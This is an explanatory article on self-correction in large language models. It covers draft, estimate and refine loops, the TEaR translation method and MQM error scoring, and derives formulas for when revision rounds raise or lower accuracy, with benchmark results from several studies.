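# Self-correction in large language models: estimating errors, then refining

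## The three steps: draft, estimate, refine

Self-correction is a procedure for improving a large language model's output. The model writes a draft, someone or something lists the draft's errors, and the model uses the list to rewrite it. This happens at inference, when a trained model answers a request, and doesn't change the model's weights. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats the best-known form of self-correction as one of several ways to improve an answer by using more computation.

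Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, divide the usual version into three stages. Each stage is one call to a model:

| Call | What the model receives | What it returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | The task and the input | The draft: a first output that nobody has checked or revised |
| Estimate | The input, the draft, and instructions on what counts as an error | The error estimate: whether the draft has errors and, if so, which, where and how serious |
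| Refine | The input, the draft and the error estimate | The revised text |

In the simplest setup, the calls share no memory, so the model receives only what the operator's code copies into each prompt. A second round uses the revised text as its draft and adds one more estimate call and one more refine call, so one round takes three calls and two rounds take five, as Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) count them in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*.

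### Where the error information comes from

"Self-correction" can mean two rather different things. In intrinsic self-correction, a term that Huang and colleagues define, the same model drafts, estimates and refines with no outside information. In the other kind, the model revises its draft using external feedback, such as a translator's notes, a failed software test, a search result or comments from a different model. A code interpreter that reports a crash gives the model a fact it did not have, whereas rereading its own draft gives it nothing new except another prompt. Good results with external feedback are therefore weak evidence that intrinsic self-correction works.

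Some early experiments used an oracle label, meaning the known correct answer, to decide when to stop refining. The experimenter checks each answer against the label and halts the loop as soon as the answer is right, so the model can never spoil a correct draft. Real users don't have this large advantage because, as Huang and colleagues point out, anyone who already has the answer has little reason to ask a model for it.

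Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) introduced the general form of this loop in *Self-Refine*, basing it on how people revise their own writing. A single model performs all three steps without further training. The loop ends when the output stops improving or after a fixed number of rounds. Madaan and colleagues reported gains over first outputs, though the extent of those gains depends considerably on the task.

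Machine translation researchers were trying simpler methods at about the same time. The simplest is just to ask the model to improve the text, which Kamoi and colleagues call direct refinement. One such prompt labels the draft "Bad Target", whatever its quality, and requests a better translation without any explanation. In *Leveraging GPT-4 for Automatic Translation Post-Editing*, from 2023, GPT-4 first proposes improvements to another system's translation and then writes the improved version, all in one response. Neither prompt includes a separate step for deciding whether the draft needs work.

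TEaR, short for Translate, Estimate, and Refine, uses a separate model call to decide whether a draft needs revision. The preprint (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini-Pro and Claude-2, while the published version (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses GPT-4o mini. All four models are now old, so the exact numbers are more dated than the design. The separate call reduces how many drafts the model revises. Of 2,037 English–Chinese drafts, TEaR revised 693, compared with 1,854 for the "Bad Target" prompt and 1,694 for the propose-then-rewrite prompt.

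### One headline through the loop

Feng and colleagues illustrate TEaR with a newspaper headline that the model has to put into German.

| Stage | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Source | Boris Johnson teeters on edge of favour with Tory MPs |
| Draft | Boris Johnson ist bei Tory-Abgeordneten völlig in der Gunst |
| Error estimate | Major: accuracy/mistranslation, "völlig in der Gunst". Minor: style/awkward, "Abgeordneten" |
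| Revised text | Boris Johnson Beliebtheit bei Tory-MPs steht auf der Kippe |

The draft comes from a one-line request for a German translation. It means roughly that Johnson is completely in favour with Tory MPs, which misses the point of the headline, and the German is not idiomatic.

In the estimate step, the model receives the source, the draft, a list of error categories and definitions of three severity levels. It returns two entries, each with a severity, a category and the words containing the error. The refine prompt repeats the source and the draft, adds the sentence "I'm not satisfied with this target, because some defects exist", and includes the two entries. It also instructs the model to find each marked span, work out what is wrong, fix it, and reread the result as a native speaker would.

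The revised headline says that Johnson's popularity with Tory MPs hangs in the balance. This is the right meaning, and a German newspaper might well use the idiom. But the revision also introduces a grammatical error, since "Boris Johnson Beliebtheit" lacks the genitive -s and should read "Boris Johnsons Beliebtheit". The minor error listed in the estimate is also doubtful. "Abgeordnete" is the ordinary German word for members of parliament, and the refine step replaced it with an English abbreviation. The headline is much better on balance, but even in this showcase example the model fixes a serious error, acts on a questionable one and introduces a small new one.

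If the estimate had been "no error", the loop would have ended after two calls, with the draft as the final output. In later rounds, too, a translation that receives "no error" is not changed again.

The estimate determines whether the draft is revised and supplies the instructions for the revision. If it misses an error, a bad draft gets through. If it reports an error that isn't there, a good draft is sent for revision with instructions to fix defects it doesn't have. The likely result is over-correction, which means changing text that was already right and often making it worse. The detection rate, r, is the share of wrong drafts that the estimate flags, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct drafts that it flags.

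The wording of the estimation prompt affects both. In zero-shot estimation the prompt contains the categories, the severity definitions and the text to check, and nothing else. In few-shot estimation it also includes a few drafts with their errors already marked. TEaR's few-shot prompt has three of these, one each for Chinese–English, English–German and English–Czech, and the same three serve for every language pair. The Chinese–English one is an advertisement for a listings website, in which the words "of high-speed rail" have turned up in the translation with no basis in the source. The annotation marks them as a critical addition. It marks "go to the reviews", a garbled rendering of the site's name, as a major mistranslation, and a clumsy "etc.," as minor. Feng and colleagues got better estimates with such examples than without them. (The draft call can also be zero-shot or few-shot. The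 preprint tried both, with five sample translations in the few-shot version, and the published paper used none.)

### MQM, the scheme behind the error marks

The categories and severities come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, a framework for human evaluation of translations that grew out of two European Union projects between 2012 and 2018. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it for WMT, the annual machine translation conference and competition, and most later work follows their version. Professional translators read each segment (usually a sentence) in the context of its document, highlight up to five errors, and give each a category and a severity. The main categories are:

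- accuracy, which covers mistranslations, omissions, additions and untranslated text
- fluency, which covers grammar, spelling, punctuation and register
- terminology
- style
- locale conventions, such as the format of dates and currencies

A major error may confuse or mislead the reader. A minor one is noticeable but does no harm to the meaning, and a neutral mark records only the annotator's preference. The score of a segment is a weighted sum:

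MQM score = 5 × (major errors) + 1 × (minor errors)

Lower scores are better. A minor punctuation error adds only 0.1, a neutral mark adds nothing, and a segment too garbled to annotate gets 25, the worst possible score. Johnson's first headline would score 6 based on the errors in the estimate. The revised one would probably score 1, for the missing -s.

TEaR's severity levels differ from this, which matters for anyone who copies its prompt. Freitag and colleagues had dropped the "critical" level because what counts as critical depends on the application and the line between critical and major would be highly subjective. Feng and colleagues restored it, with an automatic score of 25, and defined all three severities by how far an error hinders comprehension. Those definitions fit the Johnson draft badly, because a reader would understand it without much trouble but come away believing something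 false.

Even professional annotators disagree about MQM marks. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, which it notes is significantly better than for other evaluation protocols. A model's error estimate can therefore differ from one annotator's marks without being wrong. Published MQM scores may also come from a model instead of people, as in the 2025 TEaR paper, which used GPT-4 Turbo.

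### Scoring the result

MQM annotation is slow and costs money, so most experiments with the loop also report automatic scores. BLEU, the oldest of these in common use, counts how many short word sequences in the output also occur in a human reference translation, and penalizes output that is too short. Because it measures overlap in wording, a correct paraphrase can score badly. COMET, a metric trained on human quality ratings from earlier WMT campaigns, predicts a score from the source, the output and the reference. A variant called COMETKiwi works without a reference.

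Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023), in *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, compared such metrics with professional MQM ratings and averaged the correlations over ten tasks. BLEU reached 0.696, COMET reached 0.779, and GEMBA-MQM, which is essentially GPT-4 prompted to mark errors in the MQM style, reached 0.802. That is encouraging for the loop because TEaR's estimation prompt uses the same approach. But the average includes tasks that only require ranking whole translation systems, which is easier than finding the faulty words in one sentence.

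COMET and BLEU scores can also move in opposite directions. In the 2024 preprint, GPT-3.5-turbo flagged 94 of its own Chinese–English drafts for revision. After the refine step, their COMET score rose from 78.67 to 79.50, while BLEU fell from 24.70 to 24.36. This could happen if the rewrites kept the reference's meaning but moved away from its wording, or if COMET's biases happened to raise their scores.

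A human preference test helps settle such cases. Feng and colleagues showed bilingual graduate students a source sentence with two candidate translations and asked them to pick the better one. The test shows which translation readers prefer, but not what was wrong with the other one or how much worse it was.

### The observation that motivated TEaR

GPT-4 was among the strongest entrants at WMT in 2023, but Feng and colleagues found that only 332 of its 1,976 Chinese–English translations had no errors marked in human MQM annotation. That denominator looks wrong, because Freitag and colleagues report that annotators rated only 1,177 of the 1,976 segments, with one rater for each. The error-free share is therefore probably nearer 28% than 17%. Most of the translations still had something wrong with them, though usually not much. GPT-4's average MQM score was 2.31, equivalent to a couple of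 minor errors per segment and second-best among the systems. The human reference translation scored 4.83, worse than most of the machines, and a second check confirmed that it contained many errors.

Feng and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the human annotations and prompted it to correct its translations. They report that it resolved many of the errors and give one example. GPT-4's original translation was a short sentence saying that smugglers "unable to cross borders due to travel restrictions" might need other routes and methods. The annotator had marked two minor errors, one in grammar and one in style. With those marks in the prompt, GPT-4 produced a longer sentence about traffickers who "might be compelled to seek alternative pathways and strategies", and the COMET score rose from 83.29 to 84.22.

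The repair is not very convincing. Many readers would prefer the first version, which is shorter and plainer. COMET scored both versions against a reference in which the traffickers discover "elective courses and methods to cross nations", so a gain of 0.93 on this sentence means little. The general claim that a model that has located its errors can often fix them is more plausible than this example. The Johnson headline shows the same ability on an error that mattered.

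In the GPT-4 test, though, the knowledge came from a professional translator, which makes it external feedback that costs money. Freitag and colleagues put MQM annotation at roughly one US dollar per segment with three annotators. TEaR replaces the translator with the model that wrote the draft. The loop is useful without outside help only if that model's own error estimate is good enough to replace the human one.

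## Calculating the gain from one round and from many

When an output is simply right or wrong, like the answer to an arithmetic problem, a round of self-correction can end in four ways:

| Draft | After the round | Effect on the number of right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | None |
| Right | Wrong | One fewer |
| Wrong | Right | One more |
| Wrong | Wrong | None |

A round raises accuracy if it repairs more drafts than it spoils. The wrong drafts it can repair and the correct drafts it can spoil are groups of very different sizes, so a model can be good at repairing wrong drafts and still lose accuracy overall.

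Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, describe each group with one number. The keep rate, CL, is the probability that a right draft is still right after the round. The fix rate, CS, is the probability that a wrong draft has become right. If A is the starting accuracy, the right drafts make up a share A of the total and contribute A·CL right answers after the round. The wrong drafts make up the remaining 1 − A and contribute (1 − A)·CS. Adding the two gives

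new accuracy = A·CL + (1 − A)·CS

This is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly for any model and any prompt, as long as all the numbers come from the same drafts. The letters stand for Confidence Level and Critique Score, but the numbers measure only outcomes, not traits of the model as the names suggest. A low fix rate may mean that the model sticks to its answers or that the questions are too hard for it, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between the two.

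They measured both rates for eleven models on six benchmarks, mostly by asking the model the same question again after its first answer. Here are some of the results, in percent. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, BoolQ has yes/no questions about short passages, and CommonsenseQA is multiple choice.

| Model and benchmark | Before | After | CL | CS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 71.0 | 78.1 | 91.7 | 44.9 |
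| DeepSeek-7B, GSM8K | 61.2 | 60.9 | 95.9 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K | 95.7 | 95.9 | 99.9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6 | 92.1 | 96.8 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, BoolQ | 65.5 | 75.9 | 93.9 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CommonsenseQA | 85.0 | 77.4 | 81.7 | 52.9 |

Across all the pairings, CL was above 75% and CS was below 60%. GPT-4 Turbo corrected more than half of its wrong answers on CommonsenseQA, but its accuracy still fell by 7.6 points because it also changed 18% of its right answers to wrong ones. Qwen2.5-72B corrected very few of its wrong answers on GSM8K but kept its right ones, so its accuracy rose slightly.

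Accuracy before and after a round isn't enough to calculate either rate. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 on GSM8K to 183 after one round. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that the fix rate behind those totals could be anything from 0% to 100%. GPT-4 had only nine wrong drafts, so it may have fixed none of them and spoiled eight right ones, or fixed all nine and spoiled 17.

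An unchanged total can be just as uninformative. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found that OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision, because its checking step kept every answer that the scoring script could read. The total for Phi-4-reasoning-plus also barely changed, from 1,220 to 1,216, but revision corrected 27 answers and made 31 right ones wrong. Anyone who runs a revision loop should therefore log whether each answer was right before and after each round.

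### Splitting the gain by step

CL and CS describe the whole round. If the loop has a separate estimate call, the estimate and refine steps can be described separately. In the estimate step, the detection rate r is the chance of flagging a wrong draft, and the false-alarm rate f is the chance of flagging a right one. In the refine step, g is the chance of repairing a flagged wrong draft, and d is the chance of spoiling a flagged right one.

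If the loop leaves unflagged drafts alone, a wrong draft becomes right only when the estimate flags it and the refine step then repairs it, so CS = r·g. A right draft becomes wrong only after a false alarm and a bad rewrite, so CL = 1 − f·d. Putting these into the formula and subtracting A gives

change in accuracy = (1 − A)·r·g − A·f·d

Suppose 800 of 1,000 drafts are right. The estimate flags half of the wrong drafts (r = 0.5) and a tenth of the right ones (f = 0.1), so the refine step receives 100 wrong drafts and 80 right ones. It repairs 50 of the wrong drafts (g = 0.5) and spoils 40 of the right ones (d = 0.5). Accuracy rises from 80% to 81%, a small gain for 1,000 estimate calls and 180 refine calls. The table shows how various improvements would change this result.

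| Version of the loop | Repaired | Spoiled | New accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original rates | 50 | 40 | 81% |
| Half the false alarms (f = 0.05) | 50 | 20 | 83% |
| Better repairs (g = 0.6) | 60 | 40 | 82% |
| Perfect estimate (r = 1, f = 0) | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Perfect refine step (g = 1, d = 0) | 100 | 0 | 90% |

The last two rows are equal only because r and g are both 0.5. A perfect estimate gives a gain of (1 − A)·g, and a perfect refine step gives (1 − A)·r. With r = 0.3 and g = 0.8, a perfect estimate would add 16 points and a perfect refine step would add 6. The claim that the error estimate usually limits the gain therefore depends on the measured values of these rates, and it could hold for some tasks and not others.

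The split between estimating and refining is also not clean, because the estimate can affect g. "Perfect estimate" in the table means only that the flags are perfect, with g still at 0.5. But an error estimate usually contains more than a flag. If it also gives the right location and type of each error, the refine step may well repair more drafts, and part of the rise in g would be due to the estimate. An estimate that starts catching subtler errors may instead lower g, because it sends harder drafts to the refine step.

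Some of g can come from lucky guesses. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) points out that on a four-option question, a model that drops a wrong first answer and guesses among the other three will be right 33.3% of the time. On a yes/no question, changing the answer always corrects a wrong draft and spoils a right one, so the refine step adds only the decision to act on the flag.

### The break-even condition

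A round helps when the repairs outnumber the spoiled drafts, (1 − A)·r·g > A·f·d. Rearranged, this is

r·g / (f·d) > A / (1 − A)

or, in terms of the whole round, CS / (1 − CL) > A / (1 − A). The right-hand side is the number of right drafts for every wrong one. As Reitich notes, it is 3 at a starting accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, even a model that repaired every single wrong draft would lose accuracy if it spoiled more than one right draft in 19.

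This is why false alarms do more damage as A rises. The rate f applies to more right drafts, while fewer wrong ones are left to repair. In the example above, r·g / (f·d) is 5, so the loop leaves accuracy unchanged when it starts at five sixths, or about 83%. With the same rates, if 950 of 1,000 drafts start out right, the loop repairs about 12 and spoils about 48, and accuracy falls from 95% to 91.5%.

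Zhang's counts show the same effect in real models:

| Model and benchmark | Starting accuracy | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts spoiled | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 122 of 349 (35.0%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) | −1.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 96 of 463 (20.7%) | 40 of 2,807 (1.4%) | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | +25.5 |

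Llama-3.1-70B would have needed to correct 46% of its wrong drafts to break even. OLMo corrected a much smaller share but still gained because it rarely changed a right answer. The small Llama had the same 35.0% fix rate as the large one and made right answers wrong more than three times as often, yet it gained 25.5 points because so few of its drafts were right to begin with. That last row needs some caution because a starting accuracy of 17.4% is strangely low. The older Llama3-8B reached 71.0% in Yang and colleagues' test, so the second pass may mostly have made up for a poor first one.

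### Repeating the round

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend the formula to any number of rounds by assuming that CL and CS stay the same throughout. Each round then starts from the accuracy that the previous one reached. Writing A₀ for the accuracy of the first drafts and Aₜ for the accuracy after t rounds,

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁·CL + (1 − Aₜ₋₁)·CS = CS + (CL − CS)·Aₜ₋₁

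Now look for an accuracy A* that a further round would leave unchanged. Setting A* = CS + (CL − CS)·A* and solving gives

A* = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Subtracting A* from both sides of the recurrence shows that each round multiplies the distance from A* by CL − CS:

Aₜ = A* + (CL − CS)ᵗ·(A₀ − A*)

If CL − CS is between 0 and 1, accuracy converges to A*, and it converges faster when the value is smaller.

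Two of the GSM8K results above show what this implies. The starting and round 1 figures are measurements, and the rest come from the formula.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 81.5% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 88.2% |

Llama3-8B gets more than half of its total gain in the first round. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy approaches a limit below its starting point, so every further round lowers it. That limit is rather uncertain because Yang and colleagues sampled closed models three times on 500 questions, which at 93.6% accuracy leaves only about 96 wrong drafts for estimating the fix rate. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 15% to 32%, which would put the limit between about 83% and 91%. That whole range is below the starting accuracy, so the decline is more certain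 than its size.

A* is a fixed point of accuracy, although Yang and colleagues call it the "upper bound". It equals the break-even accuracy, which is the solution for A of CS / (1 − CL) = A / (1 − A). At A*, a round repairs as many drafts as it spoils. A round repairs more than it spoils when accuracy is below A*, and fewer when accuracy is above it. Yang and colleagues' experiments show that accuracy can approach A* from above. When they set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy artificially to values from 0% to 100%, all the runs ended at about the same accuracy. When they used the prompt "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, accuracy fell towards its limit.

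When CL − CS is negative, accuracy jumps back and forth across the fixed point. In the 2024 paper, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama2-7B model only on examples that correct a wrong answer. On BoolQ, the model learned to change nearly every answer, with a CL of 1.3% and a CS of 98.9%. The fixed point at these rates is about 50%. Accuracy fell from 58.8% to 41.5%, and a second round at the same rates would bring it back to about 58%.

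The label matters because Yang and colleagues conclude from it that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction". The algebra doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because A* is specific to one combination of model, prompt and dataset, and anything that lowers f or raises r changes it. In the extreme case, an oracle label stops the loop from ever revising a right draft, so CL is 100% and the formula gives a limit of 100% for any fix rate above zero.

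### Where the constant rates break down

A limit of 100% is suspect, since a given model will surely never get some questions right. The formula allows this limit because it gives every wrong draft the same chance of repair in every round.

Yang and colleagues' argument for constant rates is reasonable for a single question. Only the latest answer goes into the prompt, so nothing in it indicates whether this is round one or round five. The argument doesn't extend to a whole dataset. Suppose 800 of 1,000 drafts are right and the model never spoils any of them. Of the 200 wrong drafts, half are on questions where a revision succeeds half the time, and half are on questions the model can't do at all. The first round repairs 50 of 200, a fix rate of 25%. The second repairs 25 of 150, or 17%, and the third repairs about 12 of 125, or 10%. Each question's rate stays the same, but the questions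 the model can fix make up a shrinking share of those still wrong. Using the first round's 25%, the formula still gives a limit of 100%, but the true limit is 90%.

There is good evidence that real questions differ this much. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* examines repeated repair of programs by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first attempts at the same task had passed. In 38% of the cases that never recovered, the model returned the same wrong program ten times in a row, and this rose to 49% when the prompt included the full history of earlier attempts. The first repair attempt produced 53% of the total gain, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a constant CL − CS of 0.47, almost exactly that of Llama3-8B on GSM8K, would produce the same figure.

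The number of rounds that help depends on the model. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude continued to improve through the third round, by which point they had corrected 68% and 61% of their errors, while DeepSeek corrected 20% in the first round and no more after that. If DeepSeek had corrected 20% of its remaining errors each round, it would have reached 49% by the third. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* tested up to five passes and found almost no further gain in information after the first revision in any configuration.

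Yang and colleagues, however, found that CL and CS stayed nearly constant over several rounds, though they checked this only for Llama3-8B. They also plotted predicted and actual accuracy over five rounds, for two models on eight datasets and for eight models on BoolQ, and the two curves were close. This may be a fairly weak test, because in many of the model-dataset pairs a round changes accuracy by only a point or two, and almost any smooth curve would fit changes that small.

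Their setup also sends every answer through another round, whereas a loop such as TEaR stops once it judges a draft free of errors. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested a loop that stops in this way, using eight models on six reasoning benchmarks. The model checks its answer, finds the first bad step, restarts from there and repeats until it accepts the result. In later rounds it flagged more of the wrong answers but left a much smaller share of the right answers alone. Part of that drop is probably due to selection, because a right answer still in the loop in round three tends to be one that the model finds doubtful. Whatever the cause, the false-alarm rate rises, so a prediction that uses the first round's f will be too optimistic.

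Their averages also show how easy it is to misuse the step-by-step formula. With the strictest check, which sent an answer for revision only if all nine sampled verdicts rejected it, the false-alarm rate was 5.4%, but the loop broke 6.0% of the initially right answers. Dividing 6.0% by 5.4% gives d = 1.11, which is impossible for a probability, probably because the flag rates are averaged over rounds while the broken answers accumulate. The formula requires all four rates to come from the same round and the same drafts.

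Unequal difficulty also makes it risky to apply rates measured on one test set to another. Reitich gave the model Mistral a set of arithmetic problems, then had it solve them again with another model's worked solution in the prompt. This feedback is external, but the gain is calculated the same way. Rates measured on a mixture of five difficulty levels predicted the new accuracy with an average error of 0.8 points when the test set had the same mixture. When the test set contained only one level, the average error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. He then added a second step, in which a third model checked and fixed the answers. Rates pooled over all the problems overestimated the final accuracy on pairs of linear equations by 12 points, but the error was under 2 points with rates measured separately for that group.

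These problems don't affect the one-round formula, since it only describes what happened. The many-round formula is more useful for predicting the direction of the change than its size. If one round lowers accuracy on a representative sample, more rounds of the same kind are unlikely to restore it. If the first round raises accuracy, the calculated limit is probably too high, and measuring a second round is more reliable than extrapolating from the first.

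### When outputs aren't simply right or wrong

Right-or-wrong scoring can miss improvements, as the Boris Johnson headline shows. The draft and the revision each contain an error, so both count as wrong, and the round gets no credit even though the revised headline is much better. Defining "right" as "no major error" would make the formulas usable again, but it would ignore minor errors.

For a graded score there is a simpler calculation. Drafts that the loop doesn't revise can't change, so

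average gain = share of drafts revised × mean change in those drafts

TEaR revised 34% of its English–Chinese drafts. To raise the average COMET score of the whole set by one point, it would have to improve those drafts by about 2.9 points on average. The "Bad Target" prompt revised 91% of the drafts and would have to improve them by only 1.1 points on average, but it also risks making nearly all the good drafts worse. With either method, the average for the whole set rises if the revised drafts improve on average.

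It matters whether a paper reports the average gain over the flagged drafts or over the whole test set. GPT-3.5-turbo's COMET gain of 0.83 on Chinese–English was the average over the 94 drafts it had flagged. If those had been a tenth of the test set, the average over the whole set would have risen by only 0.08.

The mean change can also hide a lot of harm. If seven drafts improve by 2 points each and three get worse by 4, the mean change is still positive, at +0.2. It helps to report the drafts that improved separately from those that got worse, which is the graded counterpart of separating g from d. False alarms still matter, because a translation with an MQM score of 0 has no errors to remove, and revising it can only leave the score unchanged or make it worse.

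This calculation works for any score averaged over segments, such as COMET or MQM (with the sign reversed). It doesn't work for BLEU, which pools counts over the whole test set before computing a score. The only safe method for BLEU is to score the complete set before and after the round, including the drafts that the loop didn't change.

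## Which tasks gain from unaided revision and which lose

Intrinsic self-correction has raised some accuracy scores by 30 points and lowered others by 40. The kind of task explains much of this spread, and the wording of the prompts explains more of it than early researchers accounted for. The results from 2023 and 2024 are now of historical interest because the models are long out of date, but most later experiments were responses to those results.

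### Open-ended writing and code

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks, with up to four rounds of feedback and revision. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Task | What the score measures | Draft | After Self-Refine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue response | Judges' preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Sentiment reversal | Judges' preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Acronym generation | Judges' preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
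| Code readability | Share of variables with suitable names | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Constrained generation | Share of required concepts included | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Code optimization | Share of programs made faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Maths problems | Share solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The dialogue result is the largest and the easiest to misread. The two dialogue figures add up to 100 for every model, so they are evidently shares of head-to-head wins, and both would be 50 if the revisions were no better than the drafts. GPT-4's revisions won about three comparisons in four. That is a big effect, but the 49-point gap is the difference between the two win shares, not a 49-point rise in quality.

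Human judges compared a subset of the outputs in pairs, without knowing which was the revision. Madaan and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge and report that its preferences correlated with the human ones at 71% for dialogue, 82% for sentiment reversal and 68% for acronyms. GPT-4 also scored the variable names, so for that task the same model revised the code and scored it.

One dialogue example suggests that the judges were rewarding replies that gave more information and engaged the user. A user is interested in playing table tennis, and the model's draft reply says it's a great way to socialize and stay active. The model's feedback is that this reply gives no information about the sport and shows little understanding of the user. Its revision mentions quick reflexes and hand-eye coordination, then asks whether the user has played before. Most people would prefer the second reply, but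 the model might have produced it in one call if the first prompt had asked for an informative reply ending in a question.

Huang and colleagues tested whether an unclear first prompt explained self-correction's gains on constrained generation, where the model has to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original first prompt didn't make clear that the text had to include all the concepts, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. With those prompts, self-correction raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's concept coverage from 44% to 67% in the original experiment, and from 53.0% to 61.1% when Huang and colleagues repeated it. When they told the model in the first prompt to include every concept, a single call reached 81.8%. Applying self-correction to those drafts took seven calls and lowered coverage to 75.1%.

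The same weakness may affect the other tasks in which the feedback prompt names qualities that the first prompt leaves out. Code optimization is less exposed to it, because the task itself is to make the program faster. Madaan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 Turbo write four drafts without feedback, and human judges preferred the Self-Refine output to all four, so extra attempts alone don't explain the preference. But the four drafts came from the same first prompt, so a weak first prompt could still be the cause.

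More recent results on open-ended work are much less encouraging. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 hard problems in 11 fields, including bar exam essays, university essay questions and a large share of mathematics. They ran 34 models for up to five turns, and each model could stop sooner. GPT-4.1 marked each answer against a checklist of about ten yes/no items hidden from the model being tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.8, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. A few models did improve noticeably on the law questions.

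When the prompt listed the checklist items that the previous answer had failed, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from about 19% to 98.4%. This is the most generous kind of external feedback because it reveals the grading criteria, but the result shows that the model could satisfy most of the items once it knew what they were.

The two sets of results don't directly conflict, because the scoring methods and the tasks differed. A judge comparing two replies can reward a friendlier tone or an extra detail, while a checklist credits only required content. The RefineBench problems are also far harder than a chat about table tennis. Unaided revision probably improves style more easily than content, though neither experiment scored the same outputs with both methods.

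### Arithmetic and multiple choice

Maths was the one task on which Self-Refine did almost nothing. GPT-3.5 Turbo's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the answers, and the gain exceeded 5 points only when an outside source identified the wrong ones. Huang and colleagues found a similar dependence on oracle labels in other methods. Without the labels, accuracy fell:

| Model and benchmark | First answer | One round | Two rounds | With oracle label |
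| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Huang and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonsenseQA to wrong options that often seem somewhat relevant to the question, combined with a feedback prompt that told the model to "find problems with your answer". A model that follows this instruction will report a problem even when its answer is correct, and it always has another plausible option to switch to.

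On multiple choice, the last column is mostly evidence that GPT-3.5 can guess, rather than that it can correct itself once it knows an answer is wrong. Only wrong answers go back for revision, so a guess can't replace a right answer with a wrong one. CommonsenseQA has five options, so a model that picked at random from the other four would correct a quarter of its errors in the first round. If it then picked from the remaining three, it would have corrected half of its errors by the end of the second round. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, and GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%.

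Luck helps much less on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number, so the 8.4-point rise there is more informative. But Huang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and at 1 a second attempt may be right even if the model hasn't identified what was wrong with the first.

They also tested whether the extra calls could be better spent. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read and criticize one another's answers. In majority voting, the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the scores were:

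| Responses per question | Debate | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

Debate differs somewhat from one model revising its own draft. But voting among three answers takes as many calls as one round of self-correction, which ended at 75.1% with a slightly different version of GPT-3.5.

The size of the collapse depended on the prompt when Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) repeated the CommonsenseQA test in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*. They used GPT-3.5 at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next word. Its first answers were 75.92% accurate. Accuracy fell to 66.34% with Huang and colleagues' prompts, and to 72.56% with a more balanced set that asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect. It was 76.00% with a third set, which avoided both words and asked the model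 to verify that the response was the most appropriate one.

One of the questions was where you can find a snake in tall grass. The model first gave the correct answer, "field". When prompted to find problems with that answer, it switched to "tropical forest", reasoning that snakes also live in forests. With the neutral prompt, it kept "field".

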